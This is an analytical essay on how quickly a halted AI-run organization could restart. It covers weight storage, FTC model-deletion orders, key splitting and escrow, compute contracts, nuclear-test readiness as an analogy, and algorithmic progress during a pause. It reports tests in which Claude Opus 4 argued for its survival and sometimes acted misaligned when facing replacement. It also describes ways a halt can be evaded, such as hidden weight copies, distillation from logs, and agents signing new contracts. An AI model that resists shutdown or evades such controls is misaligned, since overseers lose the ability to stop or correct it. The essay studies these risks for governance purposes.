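Unlike a factory's workforce, a trained AI model keeps its skills without practice. It can sit on a disk for ten years and then work exactly as before, if the disk survives and someone still has a machine that can run it. An AI-run organization therefore keeps most of its skill through a halt unless someone deliberately removes it.

### What the organization stores

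The most valuable file is usually the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a ten-gigabit network connection could copy it in about 27 minutes.

An organization that trains its own models also keeps saved training states. Each one holds the weights partway through training, plus the running averages that the training software uses to decide its next adjustments, and is typically several times larger than the weights alone. Like partly enriched uranium, a saved state represents work already done. If a principal halts a 90-day training run on day 60, the organization needs about 30 more days to finish from the latest saved state, but all 90 if it has no saved state or weights.

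Using a model to do an employee's job also involves instructions, memory files in which agents note what they have learned, code for their tools, logs of their actions, and the data they work from. Anyone with access can copy all of these exactly, but they differ in how quickly they become outdated and how hard they are to replace. The last column gives rough judgments because costs vary widely.

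| Asset | What goes out of date | What recreating it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very little, though the hardware and software around them change | A full training run, which produces a similar model, not an identical one |
| Saved training state | The same | Repeating the run up to that point |
| Agent instructions | Wording tuned to one particular model | Days of writing and testing |
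| Agent memory | Names, prices and passwords | Weeks or months of doing the work again |
| Tool code | Links to outside services and software libraries | Days or weeks, less with good coding agents |
| Logs | Little, as a record | Impossible, because the events are over |
| Data | Varies | Cheap if public, often impossible if private |

Many organizations will rent a model instead of owning one. Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models, advises customers on its *Model deprecations* page to switch their code to a recommended replacement as soon as possible when it retires a model. A renter halted for a year could find its old model gone and its instructions poorly suited to the new one. The renter's principal also has no weights to delete, because the supplier has them.

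Stored software causes similar trouble. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic Commits to Model Weight Preservation* suggested restarting old models from time to time, and added that this would cost more if the software they depend on was hard to reinstall. A halted organization would have the same difficulty, but one with working coding agents could probably repair most broken dependencies within days. Software aging would therefore add far less to its breakout time than forgetting adds to a human team's.

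### Orders to destroy models

If stored skill does not fade, a principal who wants it gone has to order its deletion. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a trained algorithm is a product of the data it learned from. A company that deleted only the data would therefore keep much of the benefit.

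Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* covers "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" from the users' biometric information. It also covers face embeddings, the strings of numbers that software computes from a face to recognize it. The commission approved the final order on May 6, 2021, according to DisputeSoft.

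| Company | What it had to delete | Deadline | How it showed compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts | 30 days | Sworn statement |
| | Face embeddings made without consent, and all affected models and algorithms | 90 days | Sworn statements |
| WW International (2022) | Models and algorithms built on data from children using its Kurbo app | 90 days | Sworn statement |
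| Rite Aid (2023) | Photos and videos used in facial recognition, and models and algorithms derived from them | 45 days for its own photos and videos | Yearly certification by the chief executive |

The WW International order, which the FTC says a court approved on March 3, 2022, may not have destroyed any models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), a law firm's commentary, notes that the government had not accused the company of training any algorithm on the children's data, and that nobody had identified an affected model. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) reports that the company still had to swear to the deletion within 90 days. It could truthfully swear that all affected models were gone even if there had never been any.

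Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters from 2012 to 2020. By its own account, it had stopped more than three years before the settlement of December 2023. The deletion order therefore dealt only with the company's latent capacity, meaning what it might still have after it stopped. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* notes that the order covered models derived from the facial recognition images. Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete their copies, according to the FTC. It had 60 days to identify everyone who had received photos or videos and give them this instruction, according to The HIPAA Journal's *FTC Prohibits Rite Aid from Using Facial Technology System for Surveillance*.

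In January 2025 the FTC finalized an order against Mobilewalla, which sold location data from people's phones. The company had to delete old location data and any work product made from it (FTC, 2024). The *Decision and Order* defines the affected products as any model, algorithm, derived data or other tool in Mobilewalla's custody or control, so it does not cover copies held by customers.

Since then the commission has used the remedy less. In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms is seen as one of "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained open (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The same day the commission settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million user photos to the facial recognition company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement did not require anyone to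 delete anything. In June the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) gave Kochava, another location data company, 90 days to strip old data of identifying or sensitive details and confirm this in writing. It did not require the company to delete any models.

The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified the deletion to the commission on April 7, 2026, and nine days later told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. Clarifai did not say how long those models had been in use, and nobody outside the company knows whether models derived from them survive elsewhere.

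### What deletion cannot reach

In all these cases, the main evidence of deletion is the company's own word. Perjury is a crime, and the FTC has some ways to check. It can require Everalbum to produce records within ten days, interview its staff and send investigators posing as customers. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reports that the FTC also agreed to publish the company's one-year compliance report. But none of these measures would reliably find a copy kept on a hidden drive.

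Nuclear inspectors can treat a shortfall in the accounts as a warning, because uranium that goes into a plant has to be somewhere afterwards. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so it creates no shortfall. Large organizations also make copies routinely, on backup systems, test servers and contractors' machines. If there are 20 copies and a search has an independent 95 percent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Even the Mobilewalla order lets the company keep location data for a while in backups that are "not readily accessible" after a consumer asks for its deletion, as long as nobody uses it.

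An inspector can trace copies of an organization's weights from machine to machine if the organization has logged every transfer since training. In an AI-run organization, the principal needs a logging system that the halted agents cannot edit.

Deleting every copy of a model would still leave whatever other models had learned from it. In distillation, developers feed many questions to a strong model, collect its answers, and train a second model to reproduce them. The second model has its own weights, so searching for copies of the first would not find it. Even if no second model exists yet, the halted organization's ordinary logs could contain millions of the deleted model's answers, enough to train a partial replacement. An order to delete the weights but not the logs would leave much of the material for rebuilding.

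An organization that keeps its training data and methods can also train its models again. Writing about the Everalbum order, a commentator on LexBlog argued that large companies could collect new data and rebuild their models in days or weeks. That estimate was for models costing up to millions of dollars to train. The largest models take much longer, but an organization that has trained one before knows which methods work.

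An organization that has deleted its model weights can often recover fastest by downloading a replacement. Developers of open-weight models publish their weights for anyone to copy, so no deletion order can reduce an organization's capabilities much below those of the best open model. The effect of deletion therefore depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

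| Measurement (2026) | What it compares | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | Scores of the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro with earlier closed models | 93 days |
| Mozilla, September | Length of task that models can complete | about 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity ability of the open model GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days an open model took to match a closed model's earlier score. One open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on this measure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to the length of task that models can do. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, and closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^0.8). If the best closed model could manage a 12-hour task, the best open one could manage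 about 7 hours. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from the research group Epoch AI. A principal should use the lag for the relevant kind of work, which for a halted cyber unit is 6-7 months, the longest of the three.

If open development continues at this pace, anyone will be able to download the equal of today's best released closed model in roughly three to seven months, so deleting a model of that quality delays an organization by about that long. If the organization's model was already a year old, deletion delays it only by the time needed to download and adapt a replacement. Proposals to destroy weights under an AI pause also have to account for the models that anyone can already download.

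The floor applies to general ability. A model trained on a company's private records may contain information that no open model has, so deleting it can achieve much more, provided the records are deleted too. Mozilla also found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data. People who download one can run it and train it further but cannot easily rebuild it from scratch. This hardly slows a restart, which needs only a working model. Governments could ban new open releases, which Mozilla says Washington debated and rejected in 2026, but a ban would not remove the copies people already have.

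### Reasons to keep the weights

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic called this a "small and low-cost first step". Storing weights is cheap, but keeping old models available to customers is expensive because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models offered. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026).

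Retiring a model is a business decision rather than a halt, but it leaves the same material behind, which Anthropic keeps on purpose. The company wants to be able to offer old models again to users who prefer them and to researchers who want to compare them with newer ones. It also thinks, more speculatively, that models might have interests that matter morally.

Anthropic's remaining reason for keeping model weights is that models may resist being shut down. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it was going to be taken offline and replaced. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario offered none, it sometimes behaved in ways that Anthropic calls misaligned. If AI agents resist a shutdown less when they expect to be preserved, then keeping the weights makes a halt easier to carry out and also easier to reverse. Anthropic considers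 this kind of reassurance useful, but its announcement contains no test of whether the promise changes what a model does, so a principal who accepts a shorter breakout time in exchange for cooperation is so far relying on a plausible guess.

Investigators have a stronger reason to want the weights, because logs record what an agent did, but only running the model again shows what it would have done in different circumstances. If a purchasing agent paid a fraudulent supplier, an investigator could replay the case with a different invoice or a different instruction from the manager. That requires the original weights, along with the instructions, memory and tools as they were on the day of the payment. The Everalbum order allows for this by letting the company keep material that an agency requests or the law requires, including evidence for pending litigation. The company must describe what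 it is keeping and why. Once the obligation ends, it has 30 days to delete the material and swear that it has done so.

Halts can also be mistakes. Suppose a hospital's managers stop a scheduling model because a report says it puts some patients at the back of the queue, and a month later an auditor finds that the report had mixed up two columns. If the hospital kept the weights, it can restart the model the next day. If it deleted them, retraining might take three months, and the new model would need to be tested again. Deletion is the only step that cannot be undone, so it makes sense to wait until the investigation is over before deleting anything.

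### Locking weights away

A principal can keep the weights but put them out of reach. Encrypting the file works much better than sealing the drive in a cabinet, which is the simplest method but adds no more to breakout time than the seals at Yongbyon did. Only someone with the key, a long random number, can read an encrypted file. If the key is outside the organization and nobody has an unencrypted copy, the file is useless for a restart. Destroying the key then has the same effect as deleting the file.

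A single keyholder can be bribed, tricked or killed. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir worked out a way to split a key among several people. In the smallest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one other point on the line. If the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, three holders get the heights at steps one, two and three, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the 7. One holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Using a curve instead of a line raises the number of holders who must agree, and real systems use a form of arithmetic that hides the key completely.

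Suppose five people hold shares and any three can open the file. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of being talked into a wrongful release, the chance that at least three give in is about 0.9 percent. If each also has a 10 percent chance of losing their share, again independently, the chance of losing the model forever is about 0.9 percent too. The low risk of wrongful release depends on that independence. If the five holders were AI agents running on the same model, an argument that worked on one would probably work on all, and the risk would rise to nearly 10 percent.

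In escrow, a neutral company holds the file and releases it only under conditions written into a contract. Software buyers have long used escrow to make sure they can get a program's source code if the supplier goes bankrupt. Hiring an escrow company is easier than arranging five keyholders, but the company is a single point of failure, and a thief or careless clerk there could undo the halt. The two methods work well together if the escrow company stores the encrypted file and other people hold the shares of the key.

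How much any of this adds to breakout time depends on the quickest alternative. An organization needs only one working model, so:

time to regain a model = the shortest of the times to unlock, find a copy, retrain or adapt an open model

A hypothetical firm that must stop using a pricing model could adapt an open model with its old logs in 25 days, or retrain its own from stored data in 90. Without the logs and data, it would need 120 days to gather new data and adapt an open model.

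| What happens to the weights | Quickest way back without permission | Days |
|---|---|---|
| They stay on the firm's servers | Load them | 1 |
| They go into a sealed cabinet on site | Cut the seal | 1 |
| Outside keyholders or an escrow company control them | Adapt an open model | 25 |
| The firm deletes them | Adapt an open model | 25 |
| The firm deletes them along with the logs and data | Gather new data, then adapt an open model | 120 |

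Locking the weights away adds as much breakout time as deleting them, and if the firm gets permission to resume, it could be running again as soon as the keyholders meet. The principal could lock up the logs and data in the same way, which would add more time. A hidden copy would cut all five breakout times to about a day.

The protection also weakens each time someone runs the model, even for an investigation. Running it requires decrypting the weights onto a machine, and anyone with access to that machine can then make a copy that needs no key. An investigator should therefore use an offline computer that the halted organization does not control, and wipe it afterwards.

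## Contracts, budgets and standby readiness

A firm that gets its model back still needs machines to run it on and supplies, which usually come from other companies. Managers who defy a halt order can ignore a lapsed permit, but they can't make a cloud provider or a chemical supplier honor a contract that no longer exists. Losing these contracts can therefore delay a restart as much as losing equipment such as a furnace.

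### Stop work or terminate

US government purchasing rules provide two ways to halt a contractor's work. A stop-work order pauses the work and leaves the contract in force. A termination for convenience ends all or part of the contract, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong.

The stop-work clause, as published on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, works like this:

1. The contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government, delivers a written stop-work order.
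2. The contractor complies immediately and takes all reasonable steps to keep down the cost of the paused work.
3. Within 90 days, or longer if both sides agree, the officer either cancels the order or terminates the work.
4. If the officer cancels the order, or the period runs out, the contractor must resume.
5. The officer then adjusts the contract to allow for the interruption.

In the version that Brookhaven National Laboratory uses, the adjustment can change the delivery schedule, estimated cost and contractor's fee, so the buyer can have to pay for the pause. The contractor can keep its staff, tools, half-finished goods and subcontracts, but its duty to limit costs gives it a reason to move idle people to other jobs.

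Under step 4, a halt can end even if the principal wants it to last. An order delivered on March 1 expires on May 30. If the officer forgets about it, the contractor must then restart work. The officer can extend the order only with the contractor's agreement.

A termination has the opposite default. Under FAR's *52.249-2 Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012), the officer sends a notice stating how much of the work ends and when. The contractor must start winding down immediately, even before the two sides agree on what the government owes. SamSearch's *FAR 52.249-2 Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2026), a plain-English summary, lists the other matters to settle, including subcontracts, government property and leftover inventory. The government generally pays for the work done and the cost of winding down, but not for the profit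 the contractor expected on the rest. To restart the work, the government would need a new contract at new prices, and the old subcontractors may have sold their capacity to someone else.

One purchase order in Law Insider's *Common use of STOP WORK Clause in Contracts* gives a private buyer the same choice between canceling the stop-work order and terminating the work. The seller has 45 days after the pause to claim for extra time or cost.

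### Reserved computing capacity

Organizations that run AI models often reserve computing capacity by paying a provider to keep a set number of chips available for a fixed term, whether or not they use them. Suppose a firm reserves 1,000 chips for a year at $2 per chip per hour, or $48,000 a day, and its owners then halt the project that needed them. Apart from obtaining chips, preparing to restart would take 10 days.

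If the owners keep the reservation, the breakout time is 10 days. If they cancel it and the provider has a 120-day waiting list, the breakout time is 120 days (building a data center would take longer). If they sublet the chips to another customer and can recall them at 30 days' notice, the breakout time is 30 days and the rent covers some of the cost.

Canceling achieves much less if the firm can rent similar chips elsewhere. If another provider could supply them within a week at twice the price, the breakout time is back to 10 days, and the cancellation has made a restart more expensive but no slower. The owners could instead ask the original provider not to reactivate the account without their written consent. The provider would then act like an outside keyholder, but only for its own machines.

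An organization that pauses a supplier agreement keeps the old price and its place in the supplier's production queue, both of which it would lose by canceling. If the organization is AI-run, its purchasing agents may be able to sign a replacement within minutes, so owners who cancel a contract should also withdraw the agents' authority to sign new ones.

### Nuclear testing on standby

Governments sometimes pay to keep a halt reversible by maintaining the staff and equipment needed to restart the stopped activity within a set time. This is called standby readiness. Nuclear testing is the clearest official example.

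From 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union voluntarily stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban, without inspections on either side. The Soviet Union resumed on September 1, 1961, after many months of secret preparation, and conducted more than 40 tests in two months, according to President Kennedy's address in The White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). Steeves (2020), in the Los Alamos study *Ready, Set, Getting to Go*, counts 57 by the end of the year.

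Kennedy authorized underground tests on September 5, and the first took place ten days later. He announced preparations for atmospheric tests on November 2 and expected to begin them in late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had resumed testing. How ready the United States was therefore depends on which kind of test counts as resuming. Steeves quotes a Los Alamos engineer who said that within six months of the moratorium, so many staff had left that the laboratory could no longer perform a comprehensive test. A simple underground shot was evidently still possible.

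In his address, Kennedy also explained why he thought the United States could not accept another uninspected moratorium and stay ready to test throughout: top scientists would not concentrate on an experiment that might never happen. His government had studied the idea and found it "impossible of execution". Ten months later, Kennedy (1963) said in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* that the country was keeping its readiness to resume "at any time". The two statements are compatible because in 1963 he was briefly interrupting an active program, while the earlier moratorium had lasted nearly three years.

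The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff feared that the treaty would produce "euphoria" and lead the country to drop its guard. As Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, recounts, they supported it on four conditions, known as safeguards:

- an aggressive program of underground tests
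- modern laboratories that would attract and keep scientists
- the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better monitoring of the treaty and of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity

Kennedy gave Senate leaders written assurances on these points, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The underground tests largely solved the problem Kennedy had described, since they gave the scientists real experiments. But they were so useful that atmospheric tests began to seem less necessary, and staying ready to resume atmospheric testing was expensive. In 1976 President Ford dropped the word "promptly" and required only a "basic capability" to resume it. In 1993 Congress barred any spending on that capability. The United States had gradually given up one of the conditions on which its military had accepted the treaty, although the treaty itself had not changed.

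### Two to three years

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992. A law signed the next month imposed a nine-month moratorium, which President Clinton extended. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016), the law also banned tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. Clinton signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, but the Senate rejected it in 1999.

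In November 1993 Clinton directed the Department of Energy to remain able to conduct an underground test within 24 to 36 months of a president's order. This was a fairly demanding target, because even when testing was routine, a typical test had taken about 18 months to develop, according to the department's report to Congress, *Nuclear Test Readiness* (2011).

The department was confident of meeting the target at first, but later reviews found that losses of staff and equipment had made 36 months more likely than 24. In 2003 Congress began paying to repair the program. Staff updated the test plans, replaced expired components and restored instruments. In July 2006 they rehearsed much of the work of a nuclear test with Unicorn, an experiment that compressed plutonium in a vertical hole without causing a nuclear explosion. The department then considered 24 months a reliable estimate, although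 the Senate had voted for 18. Funding peaked that year and then fell, and readiness has had no separate budget since fiscal year 2010.

The 2011 report estimated that a very simple test, mainly to send a political signal, could take 6 to 10 months. A fully instrumented test would take 24 to 36 months, and a test of a new capability up to 60. The department acknowledged that its estimates had stayed the same or become shorter since 2009 without any real improvement in equipment or preparation. Analysts had begun to assume a national emergency, in which the president would waive most safety and environmental rules and extra money would be available.

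This is a reasonable way to estimate a minimum, because the president is the principal here and could order both the restart and many of the waivers. But the new figures can't be compared with the old ones. Even the 6-month figure is legally too short, because a treaty with Moscow requires 200 days' notice of a test.

The department's inventory also showed gaps in staffing and equipment. Of 411 key and critical posts, 59 had nobody assigned, and one contractor was covering 155 posts with 128 people. The special data cable was no longer in production, and there was probably only enough left for one test. A camera for inspecting test holes was on loan to the Atomic Testing Museum in Las Vegas, which had agreed to return it if needed.

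According to Steeves, the outlook had worsened by 2020. A large crane for lowering test equipment had been scrapped, and the cables had spent almost thirty years in the desert. Greater Las Vegas had grown from 700,000 people in 1992 to 2.1 million. Two former test experts thought resuming tests could take five to ten years. Defense Daily's *DoE Could be Ready to Go With Minimal Nuke Test in Nevada* reports a Pentagon official's view that a test with minimal instruments would take only months. In October 2025, ExchangeMonitor (2025) still gave the time as 24 to 36 months.

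| Date | Who gave the figure | Kind of test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Presidential directive | Underground test | 24 to 36 months |
| 2006 | Department of Energy | Underground test | 24 months, less if simple |
| 2011 | Department of Energy | Very simple test | 6 to 10 months |
| 2011 | Department of Energy | Fully instrumented test | 24 to 36 months |
| 2020 | Two former test experts | Return to testing | 5 to 10 years |
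| 2025 | ExchangeMonitor | Underground test | 24 to 36 months |

Different end points explain why some estimates are in months and others in years, but not why the official figure was the same in 2025 as in 1993, even though most of the experienced staff had retired and much of the equipment had decayed. That figure looks more like a requirement that officials repeat than a measurement. The longer estimate is only the opinion of two people, and Steeves notes that nobody had formally tried to produce a better one.

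A rehearsal would be much better evidence of readiness. Medalia reports that Barry Hannah, a Navy warhead official, proposed preparing a shaft every year, lowering a dummy device and its instruments into it, and sealing the hole. NNSA summarizes an order for the Nevada site that required full-scale exercises while testing was halted. But NNSA headquarters set each year's work based on the available funding.

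The cost of readiness is hard to establish because most of it now falls within the program that keeps warheads reliable without testing them. Congress gave that program $68.9 billion for fiscal years 1996 to 2008, an average of $5.3 billion a year, most of which would have been necessary anyway. Supporters of a test ban cite such sums as proof that the government kept its promises, while opponents point to the loss of veteran designers. Medalia comments that "money measures input, not output", and the decay in Nevada supports this.

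### After the October 2025 instruction

In late October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that the Department of Energy does this testing, and that some people thought he meant testing missiles rather than setting off nuclear explosions. Later statements by the vice president and the secretary of defense did not clear this up. European Leadership Network's *Tried and tested* (2025) warned that the announcement had already increased concern about the norm against testing. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that experts agreed other countries would resume testing if the United States did, and would use the tests to catch up.

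That same month, Scheber (2025) urged the government to restore the ability to conduct a fully instrumented test within two years. He also proposed holding money in an "escrow" account until it was needed to start preparations. This would avoid the wait for funding approval, but it would not train staff or replace old cable in the meantime.

By October 2026 the United States had announced no nuclear explosion. In April, Energy Secretary Chris Wright stressed non-explosive tests, and a Nevada congresswoman warned that unstable funding could delay projects at the test site, according to ExchangeMonitor's *EnergySec stresses importance of NNSS and non-explosive tests* (2026). On September 30, NNSA set off chemical explosives underground at the site to improve detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The experiment imitated a "decoupled" explosion, in which a tester muffles the shock by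 firing the device in a large cavity, a method China has allegedly used (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Better detection shortens response time but does not bring an American test any closer.

Counted from October 2025, the official readiness time would end between October 2027 and October 2028, so the lack of an explosion does not show that it was wrong. A very simple test should have been possible by the end of August 2026 if the 2011 estimate still held, but the president had probably not ordered one. A rushed test would have needed extra money at the Nevada site, which in April was still struggling to secure steady funding for its ordinary work.

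### What a readiness budget reveals

Spending on readiness can be better evidence of intent than a promise not to restart, because keeping a restart possible costs money. In 2002, when the Bush administration planned to shorten the 24 to 36 months needed to resume nuclear testing, one critic argued that more money for readiness would in effect approve testing in advance. Funding rose until 2006, but no test followed. The government was paying for an option it didn't expect to use, and the 2011 report called a return to testing a "low probability" event.

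How much the spending reveals depends on what the option is worth. An organization that chooses freely and wants value for money will pay only if the chance of resuming is at least:

break-even chance = cost of keeping the capacity ÷ cost of the delay it avoids

The firm with 1,000 chips would pay $4.32 million to keep them idle for 90 days. If it resumed then, the reservation would save it 110 days of waiting. If each day of delay costs $80,000, that saves $8.8 million, so the firm breaks even if the chance of resuming is 49 percent. If it keeps paying voluntarily, it probably thinks the chance is about even or better. For a government that thinks its nuclear deterrent might one day depend on a test, a delay could be so harmful that readiness is worth buying even if the chance of resuming tests is below 1 percent.

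The calculation is not evidence of the firm's intentions if the contract obliges it to pay for the full year anyway. An AI purchasing agent may also have renewed the reservation without anyone deciding to keep the option open. Or the principal may have ordered the organization to stay ready, as Clinton did in 1993, in which case the spending is evidence of the principal's intentions, not the organization's.

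Low visible spending doesn't prove good intentions. The Soviet Union prepared in secret for many months before it resumed nuclear testing in September 1961. Capacity can also be hard to see when it is funded as part of permitted work, as in the American budget since readiness lost its separate funding.

The individual items in a budget often reveal more than the total. Maintaining a crane keeps a test possible, but crews build the rack that holds the device and its instruments for one particular test, so an order for a new rack would suggest that someone had a test in mind. A halted AI firm that renews its general computing contract may only be avoiding a waiting list. But if it books 1,000 chips for the first two weeks of March, its owners should ask what it plans to run, because the booking is for a specific amount of computing at a specific time.

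## How breakout time changes while a halt lasts

American readiness to test nuclear weapons in Nevada declined even though the government paid to maintain it. A halted AI project, by contrast, could restart more quickly after two years than on the day it stopped, at no cost to its owners, because researchers elsewhere may in the meantime find cheaper ways to train the same model and manufacturers may sell faster chips. In both cases a breakout estimate applies only to a particular date, and it is probably wrong if a principal still relies on it years later.

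### Forces in both directions

A restart gets slower as a halt goes on because staff forget what they learned (Lockheed lost about 4 percent of its experience a month) or take other jobs, contracts lapse and equipment wears out. Aging equipment matters a lot in AI. Enriched uranium will outlast any treaty, but AI chips typically last only a few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An organization that cannot buy new chips therefore slowly loses computing power.

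A restart also becomes faster as inputs get cheaper, outsiders publish useful research, and the supply of computing power grows. The halted organization benefits without doing anything, so an inspector who looks only inside its buildings will miss all three changes.

How much each force matters depends on the critical path. Suppose a firm halts just before a training run that would have taken 12 months on its own chips. It keeps the chips, and outside research cuts the computation needed for the same result to a third every year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite. Its researchers scatter, and each year of the halt adds three months to the time the firm would need to rebuild the team before starting the run. All the numbers except the threefold rate are invented.

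| Length of halt | Rebuild team (months) | Train model (months) | Breakout time (months) | Breakout time if AI agents do the research (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 year | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 years | 6 | 1.3 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 years | 9 | 0.4 | 9.4 | 0.4 |

The firm's breakout time falls at first and then rises, because losing the team eventually adds more time than cheaper training saves. A principal who measured it at the start and again after a year would wrongly expect it to keep falling. If AI agents do the research and the firm stores them, no such loss offsets the cheaper training, and breakout time falls from a year to under two weeks.

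### Why freezing the hardware is not enough

MIRI's draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. It would also require monitoring of any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned scale, so a secret project that small would pose little threat at first.

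Better algorithms change that even if no one buys more chips. The next table shows how long the same 16 chips would take to train a model as good as 10²⁴ operations could produce when the halt began. The threefold rate comes from a 2024 estimate of past trends. Progress may be faster now that AI systems do part of the research, so the last column assumes a sixfold rate.

| Years into the halt | Computation needed falls threefold a year | Computation needed falls sixfold a year |
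|---|---|---|
| 0 | 730 days | 730 days |
| 1 | 243 days | 122 days |
| 2 | 81 days | 20 days |
| 3 | 27 days | 3 days |

Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own, according to the same 2024 estimate. An inspector might get very little warning of another improvement that large.

As training takes fewer chips, a secret project becomes faster and harder to find. According to *Is a pause enforceable*, a forum post announcing a new paper, a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, if nobody is hiding them. Scher and colleagues similarly think intelligence agencies can probably find data centers down to about that size. If a dangerous run needs 100,000 chips today, it will need fewer than 10,000 in about 25 months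 at the threefold rate, or about 15 months at the sixfold rate. The safety margin would then be smaller, because breakout would take less time and detection would be slower.

The trend may not continue through a halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) give several reasons why rogue developers might find progress harder over time. Good ideas may get scarcer, the remaining ones may be beyond human experts, and years of private research may leave public knowledge far behind. Developers also need chips to run experiments on new algorithms, though the agenda leaves open how much progress depends on them.

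MIRI's publications differ on whether a halt must restrict algorithmic research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) says that stopping the production of new AI chips might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without limits on existing chips or on research. The draft treaty, published later that year, says research restrictions are necessary. The treaty has the better argument, because ten years of threefold annual progress would cut the computation needed by a factor of about 59,000. A chip freeze could therefore delay dangerous AI by decades only if algorithmic progress slowed drastically. But research is much harder to inspect than a data center, since a few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop an alternative approach to AI.

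### A pause between two powers

Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) works out how breakout time would change during an AI pause. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their models but continue safety research, and the follower may later decide to cheat. Breakout time is counted until the follower reaches the leader's frozen level.

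The follower makes progress in two ways. It does its own research, and it picks up methods that the leader has already developed, which Gan calls diffusion:

follower's monthly progress = own research + diffusion

dF_B/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · (F − F_B)

F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. The scale runs from 0, an AI that automates machine learning engineering, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's basic research speed is a, and e^(γt) is the growth of its research capacity over time. The ratio φ(F_B)/φ(0) is the speedup that researchers get from their own models, which makes research ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap, which Gan sets at 10.6 percent. Diffusion stops if the follower takes the lead.

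Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause, and so quadruples every year. Four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year.

At the start of the pause, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. Diffusion closes a share of the remaining gap, so it contributes less as the gap shrinks and can't close it completely. The follower's own research has to close the rest, so a follower only six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. A year into the pause, the follower's research capacity has doubled. The next table converts both kinds of progress into shares of the original gap and adds the safety margin for a leader that needs ten months to detect a breakout and restart.

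| Breakout begins | Own research, first month | Diffusion, first month | Time to catch up | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of pause | 2.4% of gap | 10.6% of gap | 12 months | 2 months |
| After 1 year | 4.8% | 10.6% | 8.61 months | −1.39 months |
| After 2 years | 9.7% | 10.6% | 5.74 months | −4.26 months |

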